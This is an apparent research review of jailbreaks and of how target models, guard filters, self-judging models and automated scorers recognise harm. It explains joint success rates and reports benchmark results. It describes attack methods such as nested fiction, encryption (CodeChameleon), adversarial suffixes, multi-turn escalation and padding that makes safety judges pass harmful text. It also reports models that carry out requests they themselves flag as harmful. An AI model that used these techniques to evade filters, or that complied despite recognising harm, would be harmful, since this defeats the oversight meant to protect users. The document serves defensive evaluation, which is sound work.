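# Adversarial attacks that also fool a model's own harmfulness judgments

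## Refusing a request and judging it harmful

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them further to follow instructions but decline some, such as requests for help with fraud, computer intrusion or weapons. Declining a request is called refusal. It often fails, and users and researchers keep finding ways to present a forbidden request so that the model carries it out. An input that does this is called a jailbreak.

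A model that complies with a jailbreak often classifies the same text as harmful when someone pastes it into a new conversation and asks whether it is harmful. Harm recognition is correct classification of this kind, however it is measured. Developers have built defences on it, and some researchers treat it as evidence of what a model understands. An attacker who faces such a defence must, in a single attempt, get the answering model to comply and the judging model or detector to classify the attempt as harmless.

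### One request in two conversations

A request for help breaking into a government computer system can appear in two kinds of conversation. In the answering conversation, the request is the user's message, and the model that receives it, called the target model, either complies or refuses. In the judging conversation, a model is given the same request as a quotation and instructed to decide whether it is harmful. If that model is also the target, its verdict is a self-judgment. The model's parameters are the same in both conversations, but its output can differ because it depends on the whole input, including the instruction to judge.

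Target models usually refuse harmful requests stated in plain words, but disguising the requests makes them less likely to resist. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) gave three small open-weight models plain harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B each refused 92% of them, and Qwen2.5-7B refused them all. Of 500 jailbreaks made with ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and nests it in an innocent-looking scenario, Qwen2.5-7B flagged 84% as harmful but resisted only 8%. Llama-3.1-8B flagged every prompt made with DeepInception, which builds layers of fiction around the request, but resisted only 34%.

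Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SDGO*, ran a similar comparison on seven models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and found a gap in almost all of them. They highlight Qwen2.5-72B, which identified 100% of the jailbroken requests as harmful but defended against only 21%. Because all the requests were harmful, a judge that always answered "harmful" would also score 100%, so the comparison doesn't show how many harmless requests the model would flag.

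A model can also answer a request safely even when it does not flag that request as harmful in the judging conversation. In a larger test with four jailbreak methods, Ding, Sun and colleagues counted the cases in which verdict and behaviour disagreed. Llama-3.1-8B flagged the request but carried it out in 21% of all cases, and answered safely without flagging it in another 15%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the shares were 62% and 6%. Some of these safe answers may reflect confusion over a convoluted prompt more than caution.

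The gap between judging a request harmful and refusing it also appears without a jailbreak. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested phone-use agents, which are models that operate a phone by tapping and typing. The agents recognized a substantial fraction of misuse tasks when asked to judge them, but started nearly all of them when asked to carry them out. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) tested open-weight models and measured the share of cases in which a model identified a harm and still gave guidance. That share ranged from 4% for trafficking to 79% for surveillance, a variation that an average over all kinds of harm would mostly hide.

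### Why the two outputs differ

The difference is partly due to the instructions. A jailbreak typically wraps the request in a task, such as finishing a story or completing a program. The model has to do this task when it answers, but when it judges the request, the task is only part of the material it examines before returning a verdict. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) isolates the effect of the instruction. When the prompt asked for a safety check before the task, the rate of harmful responses fell for every model, and to below 5% for several, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. A prompt marked as having no safety check gave almost the same results as an ordinary prompt on most models (GPT-4 Turbo was the exception), which suggests that most of these models don't check for safety unless asked.

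Even when a model checks a request for harm in the same conversation where it answers, it may not refuse unless told to. Ding, Kuang and colleagues built a defence that puts two instructions around the user's text, one to analyse whether the request is harmful and one to refuse if it is. On two difficult jailbreak methods, this cut the attack success rate against Gemma-2-9B from 98% to 0%. With only the instruction to analyse, the rate rose to 87%. That figure overstates the harm, because it counts every answer that lacks a stock refusal phrase, and GPT-4o rated the same answers at only about 2 on a harm scale from 1 to 5. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the instruction to refuse raised the rate from 2% to 15%, so models differ a good deal in how often they refuse after analysis alone.

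The change of context also affects the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text on the way to its output. Ding, Kuang and colleagues found that jailbreaking moved a harmful request's hidden state towards those of harmless requests, and that adding the judging instruction moved it back. They also deleted words from the prompts to see which ones most affected the output. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap between the 15 most influential words and the original harmful request was 0.16 when the model was answering and 0.33 when it was judging. This fits the idea that a model attends to the harmful request when judging and to the task around it when answering. However, this evidence is only correlational, and an instruction that mentions safety might shift the hidden state of any prompt in the same direction.

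Training is another reason refusing and judging can differ, since safety training mostly rewards good replies to requests, and judging quoted text is a different task. Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) use this difference in *SG-Bench* to explain why most of the 13 models they tested did worse at judging than at answering safely. Their result does not contradict the others, because they used plain requests, on which refusal works best, and had the models judge replies instead of requests. The models had to pick the better of two replies or rate one reply as safe or unsafe. Judging therefore works better than refusing when a jailbreak has weakened refusal and the model is judging the request, but not in general.

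Further training can also remove a model's refusals without removing its ability to judge harm. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compares models that lost their refusals in different ways. Models trained with a form of reinforcement learning carried out harmful instructions but still rated the same requests as clear policy violations. Models altered by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, also lost most of their ability to make that judgment. Work on model internals points to a similar separation. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that models already contain information about harmfulness before safety training, which mainly strengthens refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes refusal and judgment as "different reads of the same content".

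### Four readings of harm recognition

Self-judgment is one of four measurements called harm recognition. It needs no second model, but because the judge and the target share all their parameters, studying the target also helps an attacker fool the judge.

A guard model is separate from the target model and classifies requests or answers, which it can block. According to *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), it usually reads the prompt before or alongside the target and returns a safety verdict. Llama Guard and WildGuard are well-known examples. A general-purpose model can also serve as a guard if prompted to.

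Judging the answer means deciding whether the target's reply is harmful, without considering the request. In *LLM Self Defense*, for example, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) had a second instance of a model screen the reply.

The remaining measurement is a score that a detector computes from a model's hidden states while the model reads the text, with no verdict in words. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) subtract the average hidden state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. They use the difference as a direction along which new requests can score high or low.

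These measurements can disagree, even within a single model. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe (a simple classifier applied to hidden states) to detect harmful content in two guard models, then gave the guards requests in altered text encodings. Under one encoding, after strict controls, the probe detected harmful content that the guard had labeled "safe" in 8 of 100 prompts for one guard and 7 for the other. These cases are failures of recognition if measured by the guard's output, but not if measured by the probe. The probe cannot show that the guard could have used the information.

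### Judging requests and judging answers

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a guarded system as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the user's prompt. The inner filter judges the request before the model receives it, and the outer filter judges the answer before the user sees it. The two filters may correctly return opposite verdicts. When a model refuses to help with a computer intrusion, for example, the request is harmful but the refusal is not. A request that hides its purpose well may also look harmless until the model answers it.

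*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares three designs. Judging only the request takes the least computation, because the system can stop before the target model writes anything. Judging only the answer takes more, since the target may produce text that the system then discards, but it keeps the user's words out of the judge's input. Judging both together gives the judge the most context and takes the most computation.

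An attacker writes every word that a request judge classifies. The target model writes the answer, so the attacker can influence what an answer judge classifies only indirectly, through the request. This makes an answer judge harder to fool, though it is still possible.

### Jailbreaks, suffixes and adaptive attacks

There are several kinds of jailbreak. Some use a second language model to rewrite the request until the target complies. Others hide the request in a story, a cipher or code, or approach it gradually over a long conversation. Others use automated search. The best-known product of such a search is the adversarial suffix, which is text added to the end of the request to change the model's behaviour and is often gibberish to a human reader.

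An attacker with access to a model's parameters can use gradients to search for an adversarial suffix. A gradient measures how strongly small changes in the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output. The search uses gradients to pick promising replacements in the suffix, keeps those that make compliance more likely, and repeats. A suffix found on one model sometimes works on others. The search improves only what its objective measures. If the objective is compliance by the target model, the search does not push a judge towards "harmless", and any effect on the judge's verdict is a by-product.

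An attacker can include the judge in the attack's objective. This makes the attack adaptive, meaning that it is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Security researchers test defences with adaptive attacks because real attackers can respond to a defence once it exists. Tests that use only older attacks measure how well a defence works against attackers who do not know about it. Attackers may learn about a defence by reading the paper that describes it or by experimenting. In the setting that Brown and colleagues study, an attacker can infer each verdict from whether the system returns the target's answer.

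*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guard systems, counts a jailbreak of a guarded model as successful only if the guard lets the exchange through and the target model still produces harmful content. In such tests, one successful adaptive attack is enough to establish a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a different search might find it.

Experiments by Brown and colleagues show how much the choice of attack can matter. Suffixes tuned against the small model Vicuna-7B alone succeeded on 95% of harmful requests, but on none once a second model screened the requests. The researchers then trained suffixes against the screening model as well, and some of those got past both models.

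Qwen2.5-72B flagged all 500 jailbreaks as harmful, but they came from a method for obtaining compliance, and Ding, Sun and colleagues did not tune them to change the model's verdict. The result could mean that the model recognizes harm reliably, or that nobody tried to fool its harmfulness judgment.

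## What counts as fooling a model's own judgment

In each attempt, the target model either refuses or complies, and the judge either flags the attempt or passes it by returning "harmless". A joint attack succeeds only if the target complies and the judge passes the same attempt. The joint success rate is the share of harmful requests for which this happens. The definition is the same whether the judge is a guard model or the target model itself.

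| | Judge flags the attempt | Judge passes the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Target refuses | Both defences hold | Only the refusal holds |
| Target complies | Only the judgment holds | Joint success |

The condition "same attempt" matters because attackers usually try many versions of a request. Suppose one version gets an answer but the judge flags it, and another passes the judge but gets a refusal. Each defence has failed once on that request, yet the attacker has never got a harmful answer past the judge. A tester therefore has to record both results for every version, which means running the target even on prompts that a deployed system would have blocked first.

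Xin and colleagues define success for a guarded system in the same way, but most of their results are pass rates, which count every attempt that neither the prompt filter nor the answer filter flags, whether or not the target complied. When they used the DeepInception jailbreak on Qwen2.5-7B, OpenAI's moderation filter passed 27% of attempts, but the target complied with none, so the joint success rate was zero. When they used AutoDAN, another jailbreak, on Llama-3.1-8B, the same filter passed 45% of attempts, but the target complied with only 6% of requests, so joint success was at most 6%. Xin and colleagues suggest that successful jailbreaks of the Llama models are stealthier and so pass more often. Refusals could produce the same pattern, because an answer filter should pass a refusal.

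### Estimating joint success from two rates

Many studies report how often the target complies and how often the judge detects an attack, but not how often both defences fail together. Let a be the attack success rate, b the judge's miss rate (1 minus its detection rate) and j the joint success rate, all measured on the same attempts. Joint successes belong to both groups of failures, so j cannot be larger than a or b. Adding a and b counts the joint successes twice, so the share of attempts on which at least one defence failed is a + b − j. That share cannot exceed 1, which means that j is at least a + b − 1. Together:

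max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(a, b)

Suppose the target complies with 80 of 100 harmful requests and the judge misses 30, so that a = 0.80 and b = 0.30. The joint success rate then lies between 0.10 and 0.30. The same two rates fit very different results:

| Overlap between the failures | Complies, passes | Complies, flags | Refuses, passes | Refuses, flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 10 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
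| Independent failures | 24 | 56 | 6 | 14 |
| Largest possible | 30 | 50 | 0 | 20 |

The middle row uses the product a × b = 0.24. This equals the joint success rate j only if the two failures are independent, meaning that the judge misses the same share of attempts whether the target complies or refuses. Whether or not the failures are independent, j = a × c, where c is the judge's miss rate among successful jailbreaks.

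Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, multiply the attack success rate by 1 minus the detection rate, ASR·(1 − TPR), and call the result the joint probability that an attack jailbreaks the model and escapes detection. The product equals that probability only if jailbreak success and detection are independent, or if the detection rate is measured only on successful jailbreaks. Their definition requires neither. For their own detector on Llama-2-7B, an attack success rate of 0.72 and a miss rate of 0.24 give a product of 0.17, but the joint probability could be anything from 0 to 0.24. Their claim that the detector keeps it below 0.2 therefore depends on a condition they do not state.

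The choice of formula matters less when either rate is close to 0 or 1. The bounds differ by the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b. If a target complies with 97% of requests, for example, they are at most three percentage points apart.

Some of Xin and colleagues' results show all four outcomes, so we can check whether the target and the filter fail independently. They attacked Mistral-7B with the rewording method ReNeLLM. The target complied with 84% of the requests, and Llama Guard missed 15% of the prompts. If these failures were independent, about 13% of the prompts would have fooled both, but only 10% did. For OpenAI's filter, the expected figure was 56% and the measured figure was 53%. Both filters missed a smaller share of the successful jailbreaks than of the failed ones (12% against 31% for Llama Guard, and 62% against 87% for OpenAI's filter). One possible reason is that rewording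 sometimes removes the harmful meaning, so the filter doesn't flag the prompt and the target's answer is harmless.

In self-judgment, the two defences could instead tend to fail together, because a disguise that works when the model answers may also work when the same model judges. Independence is even harder to assume under an adaptive attack, since the attacker searches for prompts on which both defences fail. A miss rate measured on ordinary jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate on the prompts this search finds.

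A low joint success rate can also come from a judge that flags nearly everything. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, flagged almost every jailbreak in Xin and colleagues' tests, but it also flagged all 50 harmless requests in a separate check. Joint success rates therefore mean little without the same judge's false alarm rate at the same setting.

### When a "harmless" verdict is a mistake

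A judge that passes a prompt as harmless makes an error of judgment only if its verdict is wrong about the text it received. For some attacks, this is hard to decide.

An attacker can encode a request so that the target decodes it but the judge does not. For example, CodeChameleon encrypts the request and supplies a decryption function inside a programming task. When Xin and colleagues used it on GPT-4 Turbo, the target complied with 54% of the requests, but OpenAI's moderation filter flagged only 1% of the prompts. The filter was wrong to pass the rest, because each prompt contained a harmful request and the means of decoding it. When the target complied and the filter also failed to flag the answer, the attempt was a joint success against the target and the filter.

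These misses are weak evidence about whether the filter can recognize harm, since it probably never recovered the request. It flagged 53% of the target's answers, which suggests that the encoding was the obstacle. Other judges flagged more of the same prompts, with Llama Guard at 39% and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at 97%. A tester can distinguish a failure to decode from a failure to recognize harm by also giving the judge the decoded request. In self-judgment, a model that decoded the request in order to answer it can clearly decode it, so a miss needs some other explanation.

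Rewording a harmful request can make it harmless. Xin and colleagues paired every harmful request in their test set with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved. If an attack turns the first request into the second, the target will answer, and a judge that passes the prompt will be right. This is not a joint success, because the attacker has obtained nothing harmful. A count based only on whether the target refused and whether the judge flagged the prompt would wrongly include it.

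Many answers to jailbreaks avoid refusal but don't serve the harmful goal. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) uses a set of 330 GPT-4o mini answers to jailbreaks, with all refusals removed. Human annotators had labeled only 73 of them as successful.

When a sender gives false context, a judge can be right about the text and still let a harmful request through. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could send the same words, and a judge that passes the message would still be right about the text, because nothing in it reveals the lie. The thief may get useful information, but the judge has not failed to recognize harm, so a test of harm recognition should count such cases separately. Some false contexts should still not change the judgment. Claiming to be a researcher does not make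 full instructions for a nerve agent acceptable, so a judge that accepts the claim has made a mistake.

A judge that treats all such context as suspect will flag honest people's prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that SelfDefend, which has a second model check each prompt, flagged 55% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, compared with 4% of ordinary harmless prompts.

The clearest errors come from text aimed at the judge instead of the target. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful, and added text around the harmful content without changing it. Adding a plea for a "safe" verdict barely changed the results, but placing harmless answers before and after the harmful one had a large effect on some judges. WildGuard, initially the most accurate of the four, went from missing 2% of the harmful answers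 to missing all of them. Llama Guard's miss rate rose from 4% to 28%. The classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests, stayed at 12%, but its miss rate rose to 94% when a long enough harmless passage followed the answer.

The additional misses were all wrong verdicts, because the text still contained the harmful content. However, Eiras and colleagues edited the answers directly, so they measured only whether the judge passes them. A complete joint attack would need a prompt that makes the target write both the harmful answer and the padding. They think this is feasible for at least some models but did not try it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) covers 15 attacks on model judges and 8 defences. Several attacks had high success rates, and no defence gave the best balance of robustness, usefulness and cost.

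People may disagree about the correct verdict on a dual-use request. One of the harmless requests in Xin and colleagues' test set is for instructions on accessing a cash machine remotely, which either a bank technician or a thief might want. Xin and colleagues treat a flag on this request as a false alarm, but someone with a stricter policy would treat a pass as a miss. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an essay on research into attacks on machine learning, point out that "harmful" has no formal definition. They add that people without expertise struggle to tell whether bomb-building instructions would work.

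Annotators agree on most answers. In the larger of Mu's two datasets, three people labeled each of 400 answers, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The remaining disagreement matters if it falls mostly on the requests an attack uses. A tester can settle disputed answers by choosing a policy before the experiment, or report the joint success rate with and without those answers.

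### Errors in the scorer

A scorer also has to decide whether the target's answer was really harmful. In large experiments the scorer is usually another language model. Unlike the judge, which is part of the defence, the scorer is used to measure results, and it usually receives the original harmful goal along with the answer. In practice the same models do both jobs. Eiras and colleagues note that developers use safety judges both to test models and to block harmful exchanges in deployed systems.

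Rando and colleagues describe three problems with this practice. Many scorers count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. Attackers can fool scorers in the same way they fool other models. And a defence that includes a filter resembling the scorer can get a near-perfect result without stopping the prompts on which the scorer fails.

The last problem is most severe for joint attacks. Suppose the same model, with the same instructions and input, both judges and scores the target's answers. Any answer that passes the judge is also scored as harmless, so the measured joint success rate is zero however well the attack works. If the judge and scorer share only some of their mistakes, the effect is weaker. In the example with 24 joint successes, a scorer that misses half of the answers that fooled the judge will count only 12, even if it makes few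 mistakes on other answers. An attack that better exploits their shared weakness would then appear less successful.

Scorers can share such weaknesses without anyone attacking them. Eiras and colleagues had a model retell the 100 answers in the style of a story, and a human annotator gave them the same labels as before. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%, while Llama Guard's fell slightly. Jailbreaks that wrap a request in fiction tend to produce answers in this style, so a scorer with this weakness would undercount their successes.

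Scorers can also overcount successes. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open-weight models with five methods and used an automatic scorer to flag harmful-looking answers. People then labeled 6,642 of these answers and found only 1,437 harmful, or about 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). The overcount was large for Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a prompt and so has many chances to trigger a false positive. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the scorer's false positives.

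The researchers also tested four other judges on a balanced selection of the labeled answers. Their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance, and they tended to fail on the same answers. Three judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy on those answers would have stayed about the same. A majority vote among several scorers therefore offers limited protection, and a judge and a scorer from different developers may still make the same mistakes.

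Mu's results look much better. He compared six scorers with human labels, using the same underlying model for the five that need one. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how fully the answer covers each. It agreed with the annotators on 92% of the larger dataset and 95% of the smaller one. The HarmBench classifier agreed with them on 88% of the larger dataset. But in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, its accuracy on answers to plain harmful requests was only 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

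The choice of answers probably explains much of this difference. Mu's larger dataset includes refusals, which are easy to classify, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses only answers that one scorer had already flagged as harmful. The near-chance accuracy it reports therefore applies to these harder cases and overstates how often scorers err in general. Because people labeled only flagged answers, the results also don't show how many harmful answers the first scorer missed. Mu did not attack the scorers either, so his figures measure agreement on existing jailbreak answers and don't show how a scorer would perform against text designed to fool it.

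Even without such an attack, a scorer can get the total number of successes nearly right and still misjudge individual answers. The scorer from JailbreakBench, another standard test set, agreed with the annotators on 85.5% of Mu's 330 non-refusals. Its accuracy and precision imply that it counted 85 successes, 30 of them false, and missed 18 of the 73 that the annotators counted. The attack success rate comes out at 26% instead of 22%, but 48 answers would be in the wrong row of a four-outcome table, and the joint success rate could be much further off.

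The scorers also define success differently. JailbreakRadar accepts partial or fictionalized help if it is relevant to the original request, while JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete answer. The human labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted instructions as harmful if the model had tried to comply, even if the instructions would not work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often compare attack success rates that do not measure the same thing. The same objection applies to joint success rates from studies with different scorers.

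Human labels are most useful for the attempts the judge passed. Among these, people should check the ones the scorer counted as joint successes, since some will be harmless answers. They should also check a sample of those the scorer marked harmless, because if a joint attack fools both the judge and the scorer, its successes will be marked harmless too.

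## Judgments tested only against attacks on refusal

Most published tests of harm recognition use jailbreaks designed to defeat refusal, not to fool a judge. Judges do well in many of these tests, and some researchers have drawn strong conclusions from the results.

### An early claim for self-judgment

In August 2023, Phute and colleagues proposed self-judgment as a defence in a paper subtitled *By Self Examination, LLMs Know They Are Being Tricked*. Their system gives the judge the target's answer, without the user's message, and a fixed yes-or-no question about whether the text is harmful. Because any trick is in the user's message, the experiment can show that a model recognizes harmful text, but not that it can detect a trick.

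The researchers used GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each model supplied 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, and judged both its own answers and the other's. To get the harmful answers, they modified AdvBench requests by hand. They got Llama 2 to continue a sentence that already agreed to help, and they framed the requests to GPT-3.5 as fiction or as serving a good purpose. They then selected Llama 2 answers that were explicitly harmful, which probably made them easier to judge.

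When the question came after the answer, each model flagged 98% of its own harmful answers and all of the other model's. GPT-3.5 flagged no harmless answers, while Llama 2 flagged 9% of its own and 38% of GPT-3.5's. When the question came before the answer, Llama 2's two rates rose to 42% and 80%, and it flagged a reply about how to open a spreadsheet.

Phute and colleagues conclude that the defence cuts attack success to almost zero, but every harmful answer in their test came from a jailbreak that had already worked. The remaining 2% is therefore only the judge's miss rate among successful jailbreaks, which is c in the formula j = a × c. It represents one miss in 50 answers, and a judge with a true miss rate of 10% would miss at most one in 50 about once in thirty tests.

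None of the attacks in the test were designed to fool the model's harmfulness judgments. The researchers tried to reproduce a gradient-based search for adversarial suffixes, but the search was unstable and never converged, so they tested only hand-written jailbreaks. Even if the search had worked, its suffixes would have targeted refusal.

### General-purpose models as judges

Later benchmarks tested the same idea with stronger models and many more jailbreaks, and had the models judge requests instead of answers. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked six general-purpose models to label prompts as harmful or benign. Some of the jailbroken prompts were encoded or reversed text, and others used role-play and fiction. A few came from PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. The judges flagged between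 61% (DeepSeek V3) and 90% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the jailbroken harmful prompts. (The paper's main table appears to swap the columns for plain and jailbroken prompts, so the rates given here are the ones that fit its results for each kind of harm.) The judges wrongly flagged between 1% and 12% of plain harmless prompts.

Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answered prompts they had classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to 30% of cases, and Mistral Large in more than half. They suggest that having a model check its own input could therefore make misuse much easier to stop. That may be true for the jailbreaks they used, none of which targeted the check.

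*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor benchmark, covers more recent models. In its tests, GPT-5.4 flagged 86% of jailbroken harmful requests and 12.5% of harmless requests put into the same kinds of jailbreak. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 78% of the harmful requests and 14% of the harmless ones. Newer or larger models in a family mostly raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more attacks. The older GPT-5.2, for example, flagged 91% of the harmful requests and 16% of the harmless ones.

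Waibl and colleagues produced their prompts without running searches against particular target models. They argue that prompts found by such searches are a poor test of a judge, because the judge's score then depends partly on which target the attacker used. For instance, an attacker could stop after a mild rewording when searching against a weak target, but would have to disguise the request further against a stronger one. Waibl and colleagues' prompts avoid this problem, but they also don't target the judge.

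### Nine jailbreaks and six filters

Xin and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of jailbreaks and filters discussed here. They merged five existing test sets, removed overlapping requests, and kept 417 harmful requests in ten categories, along with their harmless counterparts. They used nine jailbreak methods against five open-weight models and passed the prompts and answers through six filters. These were OpenAI's moderation filter, Llama Guard, PromptGuard, the reasoning model o3, InjecGuard (a small classifier for malicious prompts), and GradSafe (which examines gradients in a Llama 2 model and works only on prompts). GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful jailbreak.

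The filters stopped most attempts. The strongest, o3, let through at most 9% of them for any combination of jailbreak and open-weight model. But the results varied widely between jailbreaks.

One of them, called "Adaptive", searches for a suffix that makes the target more likely to begin its answer with agreement. The name is misleading here because the attack adapts to the target model, not to the filter, so it is a refusal-only attack. The other, CodeChameleon, encrypts the request. The table gives the percentage of requests each target complied with and the percentage of attempts that got past a filter at both stages.

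| Target | Adaptive: target complies | Passes OpenAI's filter | Passes Llama Guard | CodeChameleon: target complies | Passes OpenAI's filter | Passes Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 13 | 0 | 19 | 81 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 14 | 1 | 38 | 76 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 99 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 64 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 56 | 20 |
| Vicuna-7B | 98 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 81 | 45 |

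Adaptive made Mistral, Qwen and Vicuna comply almost every time, but none of those attempts got past OpenAI's filter or Llama Guard, so the joint success rate against either filter was zero. Attack success alone would make the attack look nearly perfect. GradSafe was less effective, letting through between 22% and 41% of the same prompts.

CodeChameleon's high pass rates, by contrast, overstate how often it beats both the model and the filter, because they include failed jailbreaks. In Xin and colleagues' tests on Mistral, 64 of every 100 attempts got past OpenAI's filter, but 51 of those were failed jailbreaks, so only 13 both jailbroke the model and passed the filter. Nearly all the filter's protection came from judging the answers. It flagged 35 of every 100 answers, but only about 4 of every 100 prompts.

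Some attacks aimed only at refusal fooled both the target and the filter fairly often. TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores several rewordings at once, made Mistral comply with 98% of requests, and 28% of its attempts passed OpenAI's filter. By the bounds from the previous section, its joint success rate was between 26% and 28%. Llama Guard let through 8% of TAP's attempts, and o3 let through 1%.

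The researchers also tested two commercial models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and added an attack called Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and escalates over several turns. GPT-4o complied with 43% of the requests under this attack. OpenAI's filter let through 23% of the attempts, Llama Guard 4% and o3 1%. Xin and colleagues write that the final harmful answer remains detectable. That fits the result for o3, which flagged 39% of the answers, but OpenAI's filter flagged only 10% and Llama Guard 11%. Those two filters stopped the attack mainly by flagging the user's messages.

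### False alarms on plain and disguised requests

To measure false alarms, Xin and colleagues gave the filters harmful and harmless requests without any jailbreak:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

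Llama Guard has the best balance between stopping jailbreaks and avoiding false alarms. Among the filters that could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, o3 stopped the most jailbreaks, but it flagged one harmless request in seven. The harmless requests were deliberately close to harmful ones, on subjects such as bombs, suicide and Nazism, so false alarms would probably be rarer in ordinary use.

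These figures also can't show whether a filter recognizes harm or just strange-looking prompts. All the harmless requests were in plain words, while the jailbreaks were long, convoluted or encoded, so a filter that flagged anything strange-looking would catch the jailbreaks and pass the harmless requests. To rule this out, a tester has to disguise harmless requests in the same way as harmful ones.

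Waibl and colleagues tested detectors on disguised harmless requests, and many specialized jailbreak detectors did badly. Their median false alarm rate was 50%, compared with 14% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, flagged 95% of the harmful requests but also 82% of the harmless ones. Such detectors therefore often respond to a jailbreak's form rather than to the harm in the request. An attacker could avoid detection by finding a less conspicuous disguise, without making the request seem any less harmful.

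### Why a judgment often survives

A search that targets only refusal ignores the judge's verdict, and the judge is asked to classify the prompt rather than carry it out. There is therefore no particular reason to expect wording that gets the target to start a task to also make the judge answer "harmless", even when the judge and the target are the same model. Some jailbreaks also suppress refusal while leaving the model's internal signal of harmfulness largely intact, and a new judgment can use that signal.

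The search may still change the verdict by accident, and how it does so depends on what it does to the request. OpenAI's filter flagged 77% of plain harmful requests in the tests by Xin and colleagues. When they attacked Mistral, the same filter flagged these shares of the prompts:

- Adaptive: 100%
- TAP: 71%
- ReNeLLM (rewording): 34%
- CodeChameleon: 3%

Adaptive adds a template and a suffix, which seem to make the prompt easier for the filter to detect. TAP's rewordings made only a small difference. The two methods that disguise the request most also reduced detection the most, although neither used the filter's verdict. The comparison with plain requests is rough because the samples may differ, but detection varies too much among the attacks for sample differences to explain.

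Disguise can defeat a judge that cannot read the request. When Waibl and colleagues wrote requests as ASCII art, which draws letters out of keyboard characters, the median general-purpose model flagged only 10% of the harmful ones. Nobody had tuned these prompts against any judge. The benchmark does not test whether a target model could read the prompts well enough to answer them, so it does not measure how often a prompt would both escape the judge and get an answer from the target.

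Judging the answer has a different advantage, because a jailbreak succeeds only if the target writes something harmful, and the judge classifies that text. The judge can recognize the harm in a readable answer even if the prompt is obscure. This is why OpenAI's filter caught most of the successful CodeChameleon attempts after missing almost all of the prompts.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) provides more direct evidence for this. It tests a judge called Jev on answers that jailbreaks drew from Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The measure is the chance that Jev scores a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.963 for PAIR jailbreaks, and 0.965 and 0.993 on two standard test sets. Adding the attack prompt to Jev's input changed these figures by no more than 0.002, so the wording that had got past Phi-4-mini's refusals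 had practically no effect on the judge.

These scores may partly reflect the ability to tell refusals from compliant answers, which is simpler than recognizing harm. Refusals are usually short and compliant answers long, and answer length alone reached a median of 0.908 on the same kind of task. A harder test would use long answers that only look compliant. Jev's false alarms on one test set were answers like these, including a Shakespearean pastiche that responded to a harmful request without giving any usable instructions.

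### From the tested prompts to all prompts

When a judgment survives a refusal-only attack, the result shows that these prompts do not fool this judge. With enough prompts, it also supports a prediction about further prompts from the same attack. For example, if none of 417 attempts gets past a filter, the true pass rate for that attack and target is probably below 1%. This figure is useful to a defender who expects attackers to reuse published jailbreaks unchanged.

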